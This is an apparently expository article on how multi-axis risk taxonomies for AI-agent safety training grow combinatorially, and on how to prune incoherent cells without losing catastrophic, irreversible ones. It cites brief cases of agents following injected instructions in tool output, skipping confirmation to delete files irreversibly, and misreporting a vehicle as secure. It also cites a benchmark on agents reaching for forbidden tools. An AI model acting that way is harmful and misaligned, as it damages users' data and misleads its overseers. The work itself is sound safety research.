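# Combinatorial explosion and incoherent cells in multi-axis risk taxonomies for agent safety training

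## How a risk grid grows to thousands of cells

A multi-axis risk taxonomy describes a dangerous situation by several lists at once, such as the source of the risk, the kind of harm, its severity and whether anyone can undo it. Developers of AI agents use these taxonomies to plan scenarios for safety training. They take one category from each list, have a language model write a scenario that fits the combination, then repeat with another combination. The number of combinations is the product of the lengths of the lists, so it soon runs into thousands. Mathematicians and software testers call this growth combinatorial explosion. Many of the combinations make no sense, and a developer who cuts the set to a workable size can easily lose the few that describe the gravest harm.

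### Agents, trajectories and scenarios

A tool-using agent is a language model with access to software tools such as a file system, a mailbox, a payment service or a command line. When it gets a request, it calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, repeating this until it replies to the user. Because the tools act on real files and accounts, a mistake can do damage before anyone reads the reply.

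The full record of such a run, called a trajectory, contains the user's request, the tool calls, the tool results and the replies. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for monitoring agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, represents a trajectory as a sequence T = {t₁, …, tₙ}, in which each step tᵢ = (aᵢ, oᵢ) pairs an action with the resulting observation. A trajectory counts as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe, even if the final reply looks harmless. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent working on a batch of files receives a warning that they carry a critical-asset tag. The agent then issues a command that skips the confirmation step and irreversibly deletes the whole batch.

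A safety training scenario is the plan for one such run. It specifies the user's task, the available tools, where the danger enters and how the agent could act safely. Developers mostly invent these plans because, as *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes, real trajectories can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect at scale. ATBench is a benchmark of 1,000 synthetic trajectories made by a typical procedure. A planner model receives a combination of risk categories and a set of candidate tools, then drafts a blueprint with the task, the steps and the point where the risk appears. Other model components write the messages, calls and tool results. One blueprint can produce two versions, one in which the agent falls for the risk and one in which it refuses, checks or otherwise handles it.

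Trajectories of this kind can train the agent itself or a guard model, which reads an agent's trajectories and flags the unsafe ones. Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to real cases. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model with four billion parameters on 2,000 generated trajectories, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark built from real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. This result covers one small model's ability to judge trajectories and doesn't show whether the training makes agents act more safely.

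### Why developers cross several lists

The simplest plan for a scenario set is a single list of risks with a quota for each. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) does this with 16 risk subcategories of 67 scenarios each, for a total of 1,072. PASTABench also uses a single hierarchy, with 5 categories and 13 subcategories for its 1,139 trajectories, or about 88 per subcategory on average. With so few headings, each has plenty of examples, and gaps are easy to see.

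The AgentDoG paper objects that existing taxonomies treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as parallel entries. Prompt injection means that someone has planted malicious instructions in text that the agent reads, so it describes where a risk comes from. Unauthorised access happens later, and the paper calls it a consequence in one passage and a form of agent behaviour in another. A web page with hidden instructions that lead an agent to open a private mailbox belongs under both headings, so an annotator who may choose only one must leave out either the origin or what followed. The label "prompt injection" also leaves the harm open, so a developer who requests a hundred scenarios under it may get a hundred that all end in the same harm, such as a leaked password.

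AgentDoG and ATBench therefore split the single list into three: the risk source (where the danger comes from), the failure mode (how the agent goes wrong) and the real-world harm (what damage follows). The risk source determines where the planner inserts the danger in the scenario, the failure mode constrains the agent's unsafe behaviour, and the harm sets the outcome. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) also crosses three lists, but they are the harmful consequence, how an attacker or circumstance induces it, and the tool environment in which it occurs.

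Four terms are enough to describe all these designs. An axis is one list of categories by which a developer classifies scenarios, and a level is one category on an axis. A cell is one combination that takes exactly one level from every axis. The full crossing is the set of all cells. If the axes have n₁, n₂, …, nₖ levels, the full crossing has

N = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

cells. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a method for predicting when an agent is about to break a safety rule, gives a small example. It describes the agent's state by the sensitivity of the data involved, the power of the tools and the reversibility of the action, and arrives at 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. Twelve rules, applied in order, assign a risk level to every state. A person can go through sixty states in an afternoon and see whether the rules give sensible answers. Few published taxonomies for agents stay that small.

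### A worked grid of 2,475 cells

The worked grid has four axes. Its 15 risk sources and 11 harm types come from *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), the successor to AgentDoG. The severity and reversibility levels are illustrative and don't come from a published taxonomy.

| Axis | Levels | Names of the levels |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 15 | malicious user instruction; direct prompt injection; ambiguous sender or session identity; indirect prompt injection; unreliable information; contaminated memory or session state; instructions hidden in repository files; tool description injection; malicious tool; corrupted tool feedback; compromised skill or plugin; exploited platform vulnerability; compromised software dependency or tool server; inherent failure of the model; misread order of policies |
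| Harm type | 11 | privacy; financial; security and system integrity; physical and health; psychological; reputational; information ecosystem and society; public services; fairness and allocation; function and opportunity; compliance, law and auditability |
| Severity | 5 | negligible; minor; moderate; severe; catastrophic |
| Reversibility | 3 | reversible; partly reversible; irreversible |

Severity ranges from negligible (a nuisance that needs no response) to catastrophic (loss of life or comparable damage). Harm is reversible if someone can fully restore the earlier state, partly reversible if repair can recover only some of it, and irreversible if repair can recover none of it.

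Severity and reversibility need separate axes because neither determines the other. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five reversibility classes and assesses severity separately, because an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime. The two also depend on different details of a scenario. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework that varies one risk dimension of a scenario at a time, makes a reversible case irreversible by replacing a soft-delete function, which leaves the record recoverable, with a hard-delete function, which does not. The user's request and the rest of the story can stay the same.

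The multiplication gives 15 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 2,475 cells from 34 category names. AgentDoG 1.5 also distinguishes 21 failure modes. If the developer adds them as a fifth axis, the grid has 51,975 cells.

Small refinements also add many cells, especially on axes with few values. A sixteenth risk source would add 165 cells to the worked grid, a sixth severity level 495, and a fourth level of reversibility 825. Replacing the three reversibility levels with the five classes of *Can You Undo It?* would bring the total to 4,125. People who propose a finer reversibility scale probably don't realize that, in a full crossing, it would require 1,650 more kinds of scenario.

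The AgentDoG taxonomy shows the same growth in practice. The first version has 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms. For version 1.5, the researchers added seven risk sources, seven failure modes and one harm to fit two newer settings: OpenClaw (a personal assistant that keeps memory across sessions) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). These additions raised the number of categories by about half, from 32 to 47, but more than tripled the number of combinations of one source, one failure mode and one harm, from 1,120 to 3,465.

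### Published grids are larger than their best data

A data set may be too small to fill such a grid. Each unsafe trajectory in ATBench carries one primary label per axis and so occupies a single triple. The benchmark has 497 unsafe trajectories for 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 triples, so they can cover at most 44% of the grid, even if no two share a triple. AgentDoG 1.5 trains its guard model on about 1,000 samples, selected from a larger pool for their value in training, which can cover at most 29% of its 3,465 triples. Both percentages are upper limits calculated from these counts, not coverage rates reported in the papers, and the true shares are lower if several trajectories fall into the same triple.

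| Taxonomy | Triples | Data set | Trajectories or samples | Upper limit on coverage (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG and ATBench | 1,120 | ATBench, unsafe part | 497 | 44% |
| AgentDoG and ATBench | 1,120 | AgentDoG, synthesised data | over 100,000 | none; about 89 per triple |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 3,465 | guard model training set | about 1,000 | 29% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 3,465 | agent fine-tuning set | 28,705 | none; about 8 per triple |

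The two larger sets in the table show that the AgentDoG team can generate enough trajectories to average several per triple. Trajectories become scarce when people must read the data, as in ATBench, or when a selection method keeps only the most useful samples, as in AgentDoG 1.5. Not every empty triple is a defect, since some describe situations that could not happen.

The ceilings do establish that a data set can look full on every axis even when most of its cells are empty. If ATBench's 497 unsafe trajectories were spread evenly across each axis, there would be about 62 for each risk source, 36 for each failure mode and 50 for each harm. A chart of any single axis would show every category well represented, but more than half of the combinations of risk source, failure mode and harm would have no trajectory.

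### What the size of the grid costs

The most obvious problem with a large grid is that it spreads scenarios too thinly. Ten scenarios per cell would mean 24,750 for the worked grid, and more than half a million with failure modes as a fifth axis. Two reviewers read each of the 1,000 ATBench trajectories, which average nine turns. Reviewing 24,750 scenarios the same way would take 49,500 readings. A developer who can produce only 1,000 scenarios has about two for every five cells, so for most of the grid an agent can't see several variants of the same danger and learn what they might teach.

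Generating data for the wrong cells can harm training as well as waste money. A full crossing contains every combination, including incoherent cells that no scenario can satisfy, such as a catastrophic physical injury that is fully reversible. A language model told to write that scenario will usually write something, and the result may carry a false label or teach the agent that deaths are reversible. Li and colleagues warn more generally that diversity without structural checks can produce templated or implausible data. AgentDoG 1.5 gives a rough idea of how much flawed examples can harm training. The researchers fine-tuned one model on unfiltered generated safety data and another on only the examples in which, according to their guard model, the agent had handled the risk correctly. On AgentHarm, a test of how far agents go along with harmful requests, the harm score was 31.91% without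 the filter and 20.32% with it (lower is better). The gap suggests that bad examples do harm, but it does not measure the effect of incoherent cells, because the filter checks the agent's conduct and not the coherence of the cell.

The third problem is that dangerous cells can stay empty without anyone noticing. The worst cells in the worked grid combine catastrophic severity with irreversible harm. Each pair of risk source and harm type has one such cell, so there are 15 × 11 = 165 of them before any pruning, or one cell in fifteen. A developer could fill 1,000 different cells, include every level of every axis, and still miss all 165. Counting scenarios axis by axis would not reveal the gap, because the set would still include catastrophic scenarios that are at least partly reversible and irreversible scenarios that are less than catastrophic.

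Giving more weight to whatever is rare is not a reliable fix for these cells, because how often a situation occurs, in deployment or in a data set, doesn't determine how much harm it causes. A poisoned plugin that wastes a few seconds of computing time may be very rare, but it hardly matters. An agent that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records after misreading an instruction may be making an ordinary mistake. Weighting by rarity would therefore emphasise the plugin case without helping to prevent the hospital case.

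The same distinction arises in research on automated driving. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) cites American data on police-reported crashes in which a car or other light vehicle made the critical move. Rear-end conflicts account for about 34% of these crashes and crossing-path conflicts for about 23%. The paper recommends that scenario generation cover both these frequent types and the rare, high-severity ones that manual design often overlooks. The AgentDoG researchers also deliberately kept a portion of their low-frequency combinations, because some could have a high impact. However, their three axes include neither severity nor reversibility, so the labels alone don't identify which rare combinations are the high-impact ones.

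## Why some cells make no sense, and how to repair the axes

A cell is incoherent only if its levels contradict one another by definition, or if the available tools and environment can't produce that combination. Some of the other cells in the 2,475-cell worked grid look wrong because two axes overlap or because the situation is unusual, but scenarios can still fit them. For example, "compromised plugin, fairness harm, negligible, irreversible" could describe an agent that permanently loses one vote in an office lunch poll because someone tampered with its polling plugin.

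### Impossible cells and odd ones

Contradictions by definition come from the wording of the levels. Suppose a developer grades severity by the damage that remains after every possible repair. A fully reversible harm leaves no damage, so "catastrophic and reversible" is a contradiction for every risk source and every harm type. The pair occurs in 15 × 11 = 165 cells of the worked grid, and no one can write a coherent scenario for any of them.

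An environment can also rule out a cell whose wording is consistent. For example, nobody can contaminate an agent's stored memory if the agent keeps none between sessions. *MirrorGuard* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) trains a defence for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard, on tasks in a simulated desktop made of text. The prompt for writing these tasks forbids complex operations such as opening image files or extracting archives, so no scenario can have the agent unpack an archive that hides malware. Such a cell is impossible only in that environment, and a developer can make it possible by extending the environment. For ATBench, Li and colleagues similarly added simulated tools for capabilities and risks that the existing tools they had collected barely covered.

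Overlapping axes cause a different problem. ATBench lists flawed reasoning and incorrect tool selection under the risk source "inherent agent or LLM failures", but its failure modes also include flawed planning or reasoning and choosing a malicious tool. If an agent misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder, the same mistake is both the source and the failure mode. The cell is coherent, but its second label adds almost no information, and a neighbouring cell may produce the same story. The worked grid has a similar overlap between the risk source "inherent failure of the model" and the harm type "function and opportunity", which covers agents failing to do their job properly.

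Blurred levels also make it hard to assign a trajectory to a cell. Li and colleagues had three graduate students with a background in agent safety label 50 unsafe trajectories. The students matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for risk source and for harm, but 67.3% of the time for failure mode. If disagreements on the three axes were independent, all three labels would match in about 48% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on failure mode to close boundaries between the modes, so the study mainly concerns overlap within one axis and doesn't measure overlap between axes.

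Developers should be most reluctant to discard unusual cells. One ATBench trajectory combines a malicious tool with physical harm. The scenario makes sense and the danger is serious, even though the combination looks like a mistake when only the labels are shown. The tool is supposedly a read-only vehicle diagnostic. The agent uses it to check the vehicle and learns that the alarm is armed. The same result also records that the tool has changed the sensitivity of the collision-avoidance system, but the agent overlooks this and reports that the vehicle appears secure.

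Another trajectory leads from corrupted tool output to unfair allocation. An underwriter asks the agent to assess a British company and send a funding decision. The company data contain a fabricated fraud alert and a planted instruction to proceed without verification. The agent accepts the alert and unfairly refuses the company funding.

Some odd combinations are less convincing. In a third ATBench case, a tampered tool description claims that bulk messages have "implied consent", and the agent sends an advertisement to 15 followers who never asked for it. The incident is plausible, but it is labeled psychological and emotional harm, which ATBench defines by examples such as harassment, intimidation and trauma. That label is a stretch, and correcting it would be better than discarding the scenario.

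### How definitions make cells impossible

A careless definition can rule out a case that plainly occurs. ATBench divides failure modes into unsafe behaviour and unsafe output, and defines unsafe output as text that is itself the risk, "without invoking tools or executing external actions". The funding refusal is labelled "inaccurate, misleading or unverified information", which is a type of unsafe output, but the agent used one tool to fetch the company data and another to send the refusal. A developer who applied the definition strictly would therefore delete this ATBench example.

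The definition of severity has the same effect on more cells. If severity measures only the immediate loss, before any repair, a harm can be both catastrophic and reversible, as when an agent takes down an entire hospital network and technicians restore everything from a backup. If severity also counts whether anyone can undo the damage, the outage no longer fits that combination. The opposite combination, negligible and irreversible, may also become impossible, because a developer who raises the grade of every permanent loss can no longer rate the permanent deletion of a worthless temporary file as "negligible". Together the two combinations cover 330 cells, more than an eighth of the worked grid, and whether those cells make sense depends on one sentence in the definition of severity.

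Axes that ask separate questions can still conflict, because the answer to one question can limit the answer to another. For example, the tools an agent has limit the worst damage it can do. Taxonomy designers sometimes suggest that their axes avoid such conflicts because they are orthogonal. Li and colleagues use this word for the three ATBench axes to mean that each axis answers a separate question about a trajectory. A full crossing requires a stronger property, that every level of each axis can occur together with every level of the others.

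Dependence between axes can be useful. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, describes a policy model for Swedish bomb shelters. One axis listed geographical priorities, including "only largest cities", and another listed policy orientations, including the same shelter quality for everybody. These two levels contradict each other. Ritchey considers the contradiction valuable because it exposed a conflict between the sources of the two axes, a feasibility study and a government programme. He calls the demand to remove all such axes at the outset "enslavement to orthogonality".

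Ritchey's defence applies only partly to a risk grid. He wants to make disagreements between stakeholders visible, whereas a scenario generator needs cells that it can turn into scenarios. A contradiction is still useful to the grid's designer, because it often means that two axes record the same fact.

### Repairing the axes

The mildest repair is to redefine a level. If the developer defines severity as immediate loss, "catastrophic and reversible" is no longer contradictory by definition, and each axis keeps the same number of levels. But "catastrophic" then no longer identifies lasting damage. The labels also won't match those in a data set that grades severity by the damage left after recovery, so anyone who combines the two sets has to relabel one of them.

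Merging levels can shrink the grid further. Ritchey recommends starting with the finer scale and merging two neighbouring levels if they are compatible with exactly the same levels on every other axis. Likewise, a level that proves too broad should be split. Merging "negligible" and "minor" would reduce the worked grid from 2,475 cells to 1,980. However, Ritchey's test merges too many levels for training data. Direct and indirect prompt injection can probably lead to the same harms at the same severities, so the test would merge them, but an agent has to learn to distrust the user's message in one case and a web page or document in the other.

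A developer can also use a rule to derive one axis from the others. SafetyDrift, the method with 60 agent states, computes a risk level for each state instead of crossing risk level with the other lists. If a rule computed severity from the other three axes, the worked grid would shrink to 15 × 11 × 3 = 495 cells, each with only one possible severity. A rule that grades every reputational harm as moderate, for example, would silently remove 15 of the 165 worst cells.

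Nesting turns the grid into a tree. The developer chooses a harm type, lists only the severity levels that make sense for it, and then lists only the reversibility levels that make sense for that combination. Under "physical" and "catastrophic", the developer can leave out "reversible" while keeping it everywhere else.

*TREESYNTH* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to build such a tree. The models first write a varied set of sample problems, then pick the one dimension that best separates them. For school mathematics, this might be the type of number, with integers and fractions among the samples. A further step adds values the samples missed, such as decimals and percentages, so that the branches should be mutually exclusive and together cover everything. The procedure repeats within each branch up to a fixed depth, and a model then writes training examples for every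 end point. If a dimension has too many values to list, one branch stands for all of them and the procedure draws a value at random.

Wang and colleagues report performance gains of up to 17.6% over other training data in tests on mathematics, programming and psychology. None of these tests involved safety scenarios. The published algorithm also relies on the models to make the branches exclusive and complete, and has no step to check that they are.

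The tree makes scenarios harder to compare across branches. TreeSynth picks the next dimension separately for each branch, so it may divide one branch by severity but not another. A developer would then have to label the scenarios again to find out how many are catastrophic and irreversible. Fixing the order of the axes avoids this, but leaving out a branch near the top still removes everything below it.

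The remaining repair makes the available levels depend on the application. MirrorGuard starts from 34 desktop programs, such as a terminal, a browser and an image editor. Without a risk category picked in advance, a language model writes common uses for each program, then four to eight safety rules for each use, and finally a task that tempts the agent to break one of the rules. Zhang and colleagues later sorted the risks of their 1,288 task plans into eight classes, and a heatmap showed that the risks clustered clearly by application. Hate speech and harassment occurred mostly in social and communication programs, threats to system stability mostly in system and development tools, and privacy risks almost everywhere.

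The pattern does not confirm that the procedure models the real threat landscape, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does. The heatmap records what a language model wrote after reading the name of a program, and the researchers don't compare it with actual incidents. In the opening prompt, they also ask for common uses and tell the model to avoid "fictional, extreme, or irrelevant actions", which discourages unusual situations before the model considers any risk. For example, a procedure of this kind is unlikely to propose an agent that uses a terminal script to send thousands of abusive messages, though that is a realistic danger.

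The main drawback of deriving levels, nesting them or making them depend on the application is that designers can miss cases they didn't expect, because all three repairs build in what they already believe. A designer who ties harms to tools would almost certainly decide that a read-only diagnostic can't injure anyone, and the vehicle case would never appear. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, warns that people who remove incompatible combinations must also stay open to strange ones that seem impossible at first. Redefining levels carries less of this risk, so it makes sense to try it first and save the other three repairs for contradictions that remain.

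### Judging pairs instead of cells

A developer must find the levels that clash before repairing the axes, and reading 2,475 cells one by one is slow. General morphological analysis is faster. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed this method of crossing lists at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s, and *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes its later spread from engineering design to policy analysis. In the method's central step, the cross-consistency assessment, a group judges whether pairs of levels can coexist. If two levels can't, every cell that contains both is impossible.

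For axes with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ levels, the number of judgements is the sum of nᵢ × nⱼ over all pairs of axes. The worked grid has six such pairs.

| Pair of axes | Judgements | A question the group would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source and harm type | 15 × 11 = 165 | Can a malicious tool cause physical harm? |
| Risk source and severity | 15 × 5 = 75 | Can a misread order of policies be catastrophic? |
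| Risk source and reversibility | 15 × 3 = 45 | Can anyone fully undo the effects of contaminated memory? |
| Harm type and severity | 11 × 5 = 55 | Can reputational harm be catastrophic? |
| Harm type and reversibility | 11 × 3 = 33 | Can anyone fully undo a breach of privacy? |
| Severity and reversibility | 5 × 3 = 15 | Can anyone fully undo a catastrophic harm? |

This requires 388 judgements instead of 2,475, and the reduction grows with each added axis. Adding the 21 failure modes would multiply the number of cells by 21 but raise the number of judgements only to 1,102.

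Before judging the levels in a block, the group asks whether the two axes constrain each other directly. If they don't, it leaves the block blank. For example, the risk source probably affects severity only through the kind of harm it leads to, so a group might skip the 75 judgements for that pair of axes. Ritchey insists on this question because beginners tend to find incompatibilities in every block, and counting a constraint twice can rule out possible combinations.

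The group then gives each pair of levels one of three grades: possible, possible but unlikely or problematic, and impossible. Zwicky worked by hand and used only "possible" and "impossible". The middle grade matters for agent safety because it fits cases such as the funding refusal and the vehicle diagnostic. Without it, a cautious reviewer may mark an odd pair as impossible just to express doubt.

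Ritchey also distinguishes three kinds of reason for a verdict. A formal constraint is a contradiction between concepts, an empirical one rests on knowledge of the world, and a normative one expresses what people find acceptable or sensible. In a risk grid, "reversible" and "permanent damage" clash formally, while the verdict that an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment is empirical. A team's decision not to write scenarios about self-harm is normative, and the team shouldn't record it as an impossibility. Ritchey advises writing down the reason for every verdict that isn't obvious during the discussion, because people soon forget or confuse their reasons. When an agent gets a new tool, the developer can also use these notes to find the empirical verdicts that no longer hold.

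One mistake in the assessment can remove a whole level. Suppose the developer adds an axis for the type of compromised plugin. A scenario about a malicious user has no such plugin, so the group marks every pair as impossible, and all 165 malicious-user cells disappear, including 11 of the worst cells. Ritchey's software prevents this by requiring at least one compatible value. If none exists, the group has to add a level such as "not relevant".

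In a later overview, Ritchey reports that the assessment can shrink a typical field by 90% or even 99%. These figures would be a poor target for a developer, because a 99% cut would leave about 25 cells of the worked grid and remove at least 140 of the 165 worst cells. Ritchey also notes that models of the distant future often keep most of their combinations, because few developments can be excluded with confidence. Grids of agent risks are probably more like these models than like a plan for bomb shelters.

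Pairwise judgement, however careful, cannot detect three levels that are impossible together when each pair of them is possible. If severity again means immediate loss, physical harm can be catastrophic, as when people die. A catastrophic harm can be reversible, as with the hospital network restored from backup. Physical harm can also be reversible, as when a heating system leaves someone cold for an hour. All three pairs pass, but a harm that is physical, catastrophic and reversible would require deaths to be undone. This combination occurs with each of the 15 risk sources, so 15 incoherent cells remain after the assessment.

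Forbidding one of the three pairs would remove these cells but also many sound ones. A ban on "catastrophic and reversible" deletes 165 cells, and a ban on "physical and reversible" deletes 75. A ban on "physical and catastrophic" deletes only 45, but these include 15 of the worst cells, in which people die and nobody can undo it. The developer needs a rule that forbids only the combination of all three levels, and finding such rules takes extra judgements. Harm type, severity and reversibility form only 11 × 5 × 3 = 165 triples, so a group that has already judged 388 pairs can also check these and still make far fewer judgements than there are cells.

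## Removing impossible combinations without losing dangerous ones

Once a group has judged which levels clash, the developer can record each clash as a forbidden combination, a set of levels from two or more axes that no scenario may contain. A program then deletes every cell that contains the set. Software testers use similar rules to keep impossible settings out of their tests. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2019) review 129 papers on the subject in *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* and warn that too few rules let invalid tests through, while too many exclude combinations that could have revealed a failure.

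For a risk grid, having too many exclusion rules is worse than having too few. Someone reading a finished scenario may notice that its cell is incoherent, but a coherent cell removed by mistake produces no scenario, so probably nobody finds out that it is missing.

### Writing the rules and counting the cells

Suppose the developer of the worked grid reserves "catastrophic" for irreversible losses, such as deaths, and grades the lower levels by immediate damage. A hospital outage that technicians fully repair is then at most "severe", and "catastrophic and reversible" is a contradiction. Forbidding that pair removes 165 cells. The definition has to be exact, because if the developer graded every level by lasting damage, "minor", "moderate" and "severe" would also contradict "reversible", and forbidding all four pairs would remove 660 cells in total.

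Other rules depend on the training environment. Suppose the scenarios run in three simulated workspaces: an office, a web shop and a coding workspace. Four risk sources arise only in the coding workspace: instructions hidden in repository files, compromised plugins, exploited platform vulnerabilities and compromised software dependencies. That workspace has no tool that could cause physical, psychological, fairness, public-service or information-ecosystem harm. The 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of these sources and harms therefore cannot occur. Each pair covers 5 × 3 = 15 cells, so the rule removes 300 cells.

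The two sets of rules remove 165 + 300 − 20 = 445 cells, leaving 2,030. We subtract 20 because each of the 20 excluded source-harm pairs includes one catastrophic, reversible cell that would otherwise be counted twice. The ban on "catastrophic and reversible" removes none of the worst cells, which are all irreversible. But each excluded pair also contains one worst cell, so 145 of the original 165 worst cells remain.

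| Rule | Kind of reason | Cells removed | Worst cells removed | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "catastrophic" with "reversible" | contradiction in the definitions | 165 | 0 | the definition of "catastrophic" changes |
| None of the 20 source-harm pairs | limits of the coding workspace | 300 | 20 | the coding workspace gets a new tool |
| Both together | | 445 | 20 | |

For example, if someone gives the coding workspace a tool for updating medical device software, a compromised dependency can injure a patient, so the developer has to restore at least that pair.

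It is also safer to write rules as bans than as lists of what is allowed, because the grid may grow. "Catastrophic harm must be partly reversible or irreversible" and "catastrophic harm must not be reversible" exclude the same cells today. If the developer later adds a fourth level of reversibility, such as "unknown", the first wording excludes all 165 new catastrophic cells, although nobody has considered them, while the second keeps them. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in software tests.

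### Exclusions that follow from other rules

Together, rules can exclude a combination that no single rule mentions. For example, hidden repository instructions appear only in the coding workspace, and physical harm can't occur there, so no separate rule is needed to exclude that pair. Thirteen rules are enough to produce the 20 exclusions. Eight keep the four sources out of the office and the web shop, and five keep the five harms out of the coding workspace. The workspace isn't an axis of the worked grid, but a program can add it as a temporary fifth axis and keep each cell that is possible in at least one workspace.

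A constraint solver can find such consequences automatically. It treats each level as a true-or-false statement, such as "the harm is physical", and requires exactly one true statement per axis. Each rule forbids certain statements from being true together. To test a pair of levels, the solver searches for a cell that contains both and breaks no rule, and the pair is impossible if no such cell exists. Solvers are necessary for software with dozens of settings, which has too many combinations to list. The worked grid is small enough for a short script to list all 2,475 cells, apply the rules and report which of the 388 pairs of levels no longer occur.

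The developer should read that report before deleting anything, because sensible-looking rules can have a bad joint effect. Imagine that a group accepts three rules:

- A damaged reputation never recovers completely, so reputational harm can't be reversible.
- A damaged reputation always recovers a little, so reputational harm can't be irreversible.
- Nobody can partly undo a death, so catastrophic harm can't be partly reversible.

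Together, the rules exclude every level of reversibility for a reputational catastrophe, such as a false accusation by an agent that leads a mob to kill someone. They remove all 45 cells of this kind, including 15 of the worst. A solver would find this consequence, but it can't detect that the second rule is false, because it only works out what the rules imply.

### Careless rules on short axes

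A wrong exclusion rule does more damage when the axes it applies to have fewer levels. In a grid of N cells, forbidding one pair of levels from axes with nₐ and n_b levels removes N ÷ (nₐ × n_b) cells.

| Axes in the rule | Cells removed by one forbidden pair | Most worst cells one pair can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source and harm type | 15 | 1 |
| Risk source and severity | 33 | 11 |
| Harm type and severity | 45 | 15 |
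| Risk source and reversibility | 55 | 11 |
| Harm type and reversibility | 75 | 15 |
| Severity and reversibility | 165 | 165 |

Wrongly forbidding "malicious tool and physical harm" removes 15 cells, while forbidding "catastrophic and irreversible" because such scenarios seem too extreme removes all 165 of the worst cells. The two mistakes look equally small on a list of rules, so developers should spend most of their review time on the few rules that involve only severity and reversibility.

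### Rules built into the generator

A developer can also enforce the rules while generating data, instead of deleting cells beforehand. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSynth*, separate the choice of what to write from the writing. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of weighted choices, picks a plan, and a language model turns the plan into text. The researchers build the rules into the structure of the circuit. If Φ(z) = 1 means that plan z obeys every rule, the circuit satisfies

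P(z) > 0 if and only if Φ(z) = 1,

provided that all its weights are positive. It can't choose a forbidden plan, and every permitted plan keeps some chance.

To set the weights, a large language model writes example plans, and a program discards those that break a rule. From the remaining plans, the circuit learns which levels usually go together. A further calculation then changes the weights only as much as needed to meet targets for rare features. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of facts and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The puzzle results separate the effect of the rules from that of the learned weights.

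| Method, tested on ZebraLogic | Valid outputs | Coverage of rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, a language model without the circuit | 12.4% | 2.1% |
| TreeSynth | 81.2% | 18.5% |
| Circuit with rules, without learning from the large model | 100% | 6.8% |
| CircuitSynth without the rules | 32.5% | 21.5% |
| Full CircuitSynth | 100% | 42.5% |

The circuit that had the rules but hadn't learned from the large model never produced an invalid output, yet it covered only 6.8% of the rare combinations. Even the full method missed more than half of them. The tests didn't include safety scenarios, so the percentages don't carry over to a risk grid, but the results show that a method can avoid invalid combinations and still miss most rare ones. A developer who reports that every scenario is coherent therefore hasn't shown that the unusual ones are still there.

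The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct. Cheng and colleagues give the example constraint "never generate a diagnosis of pregnancy for a male subject". Some transgender men whose medical records list them as male become pregnant, so a data set built with this rule would contain no such patients. The calculation that protects rare features can't restore them, because it only shifts weight among permitted plans. A wrong rule built into a generator removes cases as permanently as a wrong deletion does, and it may be harder to spot.

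### Reviewing by hand and by language model

Rules work best for clear contradictions, but someone has to check the other combinations individually. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) test agents that order food, assist customers in shops and book travel. For each ordinary task, they combine safety rules with attack strategies, alter the task to fit each combination, and review the resulting scenarios by hand. With 15 safety rules and seven strategies, one task can produce up to 105 combinations. The final benchmark has 750 tasks, balanced across safety rules and points of attack.

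Before this review, Zheng and colleagues had already narrowed the choice to seven strategies by taking three established classes of attack and applying them only where attackers could use them in real deployments. This keeps the scenarios relevant, but a strategy that no attacker has tried yet probably won't be on the list, and reviewers who see only the listed combinations can't notice what is missing.

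*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) combines hand-made lists, a language-model judge and human reviewers. It tests whether an agent turns to a forbidden, harmful tool when the safe tool keeps failing and the pressure to finish the task grows. Each scenario starts from a combination of risk domain, workplace, role and dangerous capability, and the researchers listed by hand which capabilities were relevant to each role. Language models then wrote the scenario in five stages. After each stage, a program checked the structure, for example whether the agent could obtain all the information the safe tool requires, and a judge model checked realism and coherence.

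If a draft failed, the system retried the same combination, up to a maximum number of attempts. This is sensible for a risk grid because one bad draft doesn't eliminate a combination. Finally, 54 reviewers from 13 countries answered ten questions about the scenarios' realism and coherence, and the researchers removed those the reviewers flagged as incoherent.

Sehwag and colleagues report that 979 scenarios survived this review, but not how many were removed. Their other counts allow a rough estimate of how much all the steps together left out. In biosecurity, eight workplaces with five roles each and eight capabilities make about 320 combinations. The benchmark has 234 biosecurity scenarios, and the procedure aims for two per role and capability, so they probably cover about 117 combinations, or 37%. These numbers are not enough to determine how many of the other combinations were impossible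 and how many only seemed irrelevant.

The judge's instructions blur the same distinction by telling it to "reject if implausible or incoherent". An incoherent scenario can't happen, but an implausible one may just be unfamiliar. A developer who reuses this prompt for pruning should check plausibility and coherence separately, and delete a cell only if it is incoherent.

### What a judge's mistakes cost

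Suppose a language-model judge replaces the rules and checks all 2,475 cells of the worked grid. Suppose also that it wrongly rejects 5% of the 2,030 coherent cells and wrongly keeps 10% of the 445 incoherent ones.

| | Judge keeps | Judge deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,030 coherent cells | about 1,928 | about 102 |
| 445 incoherent cells | about 45 | about 400 |

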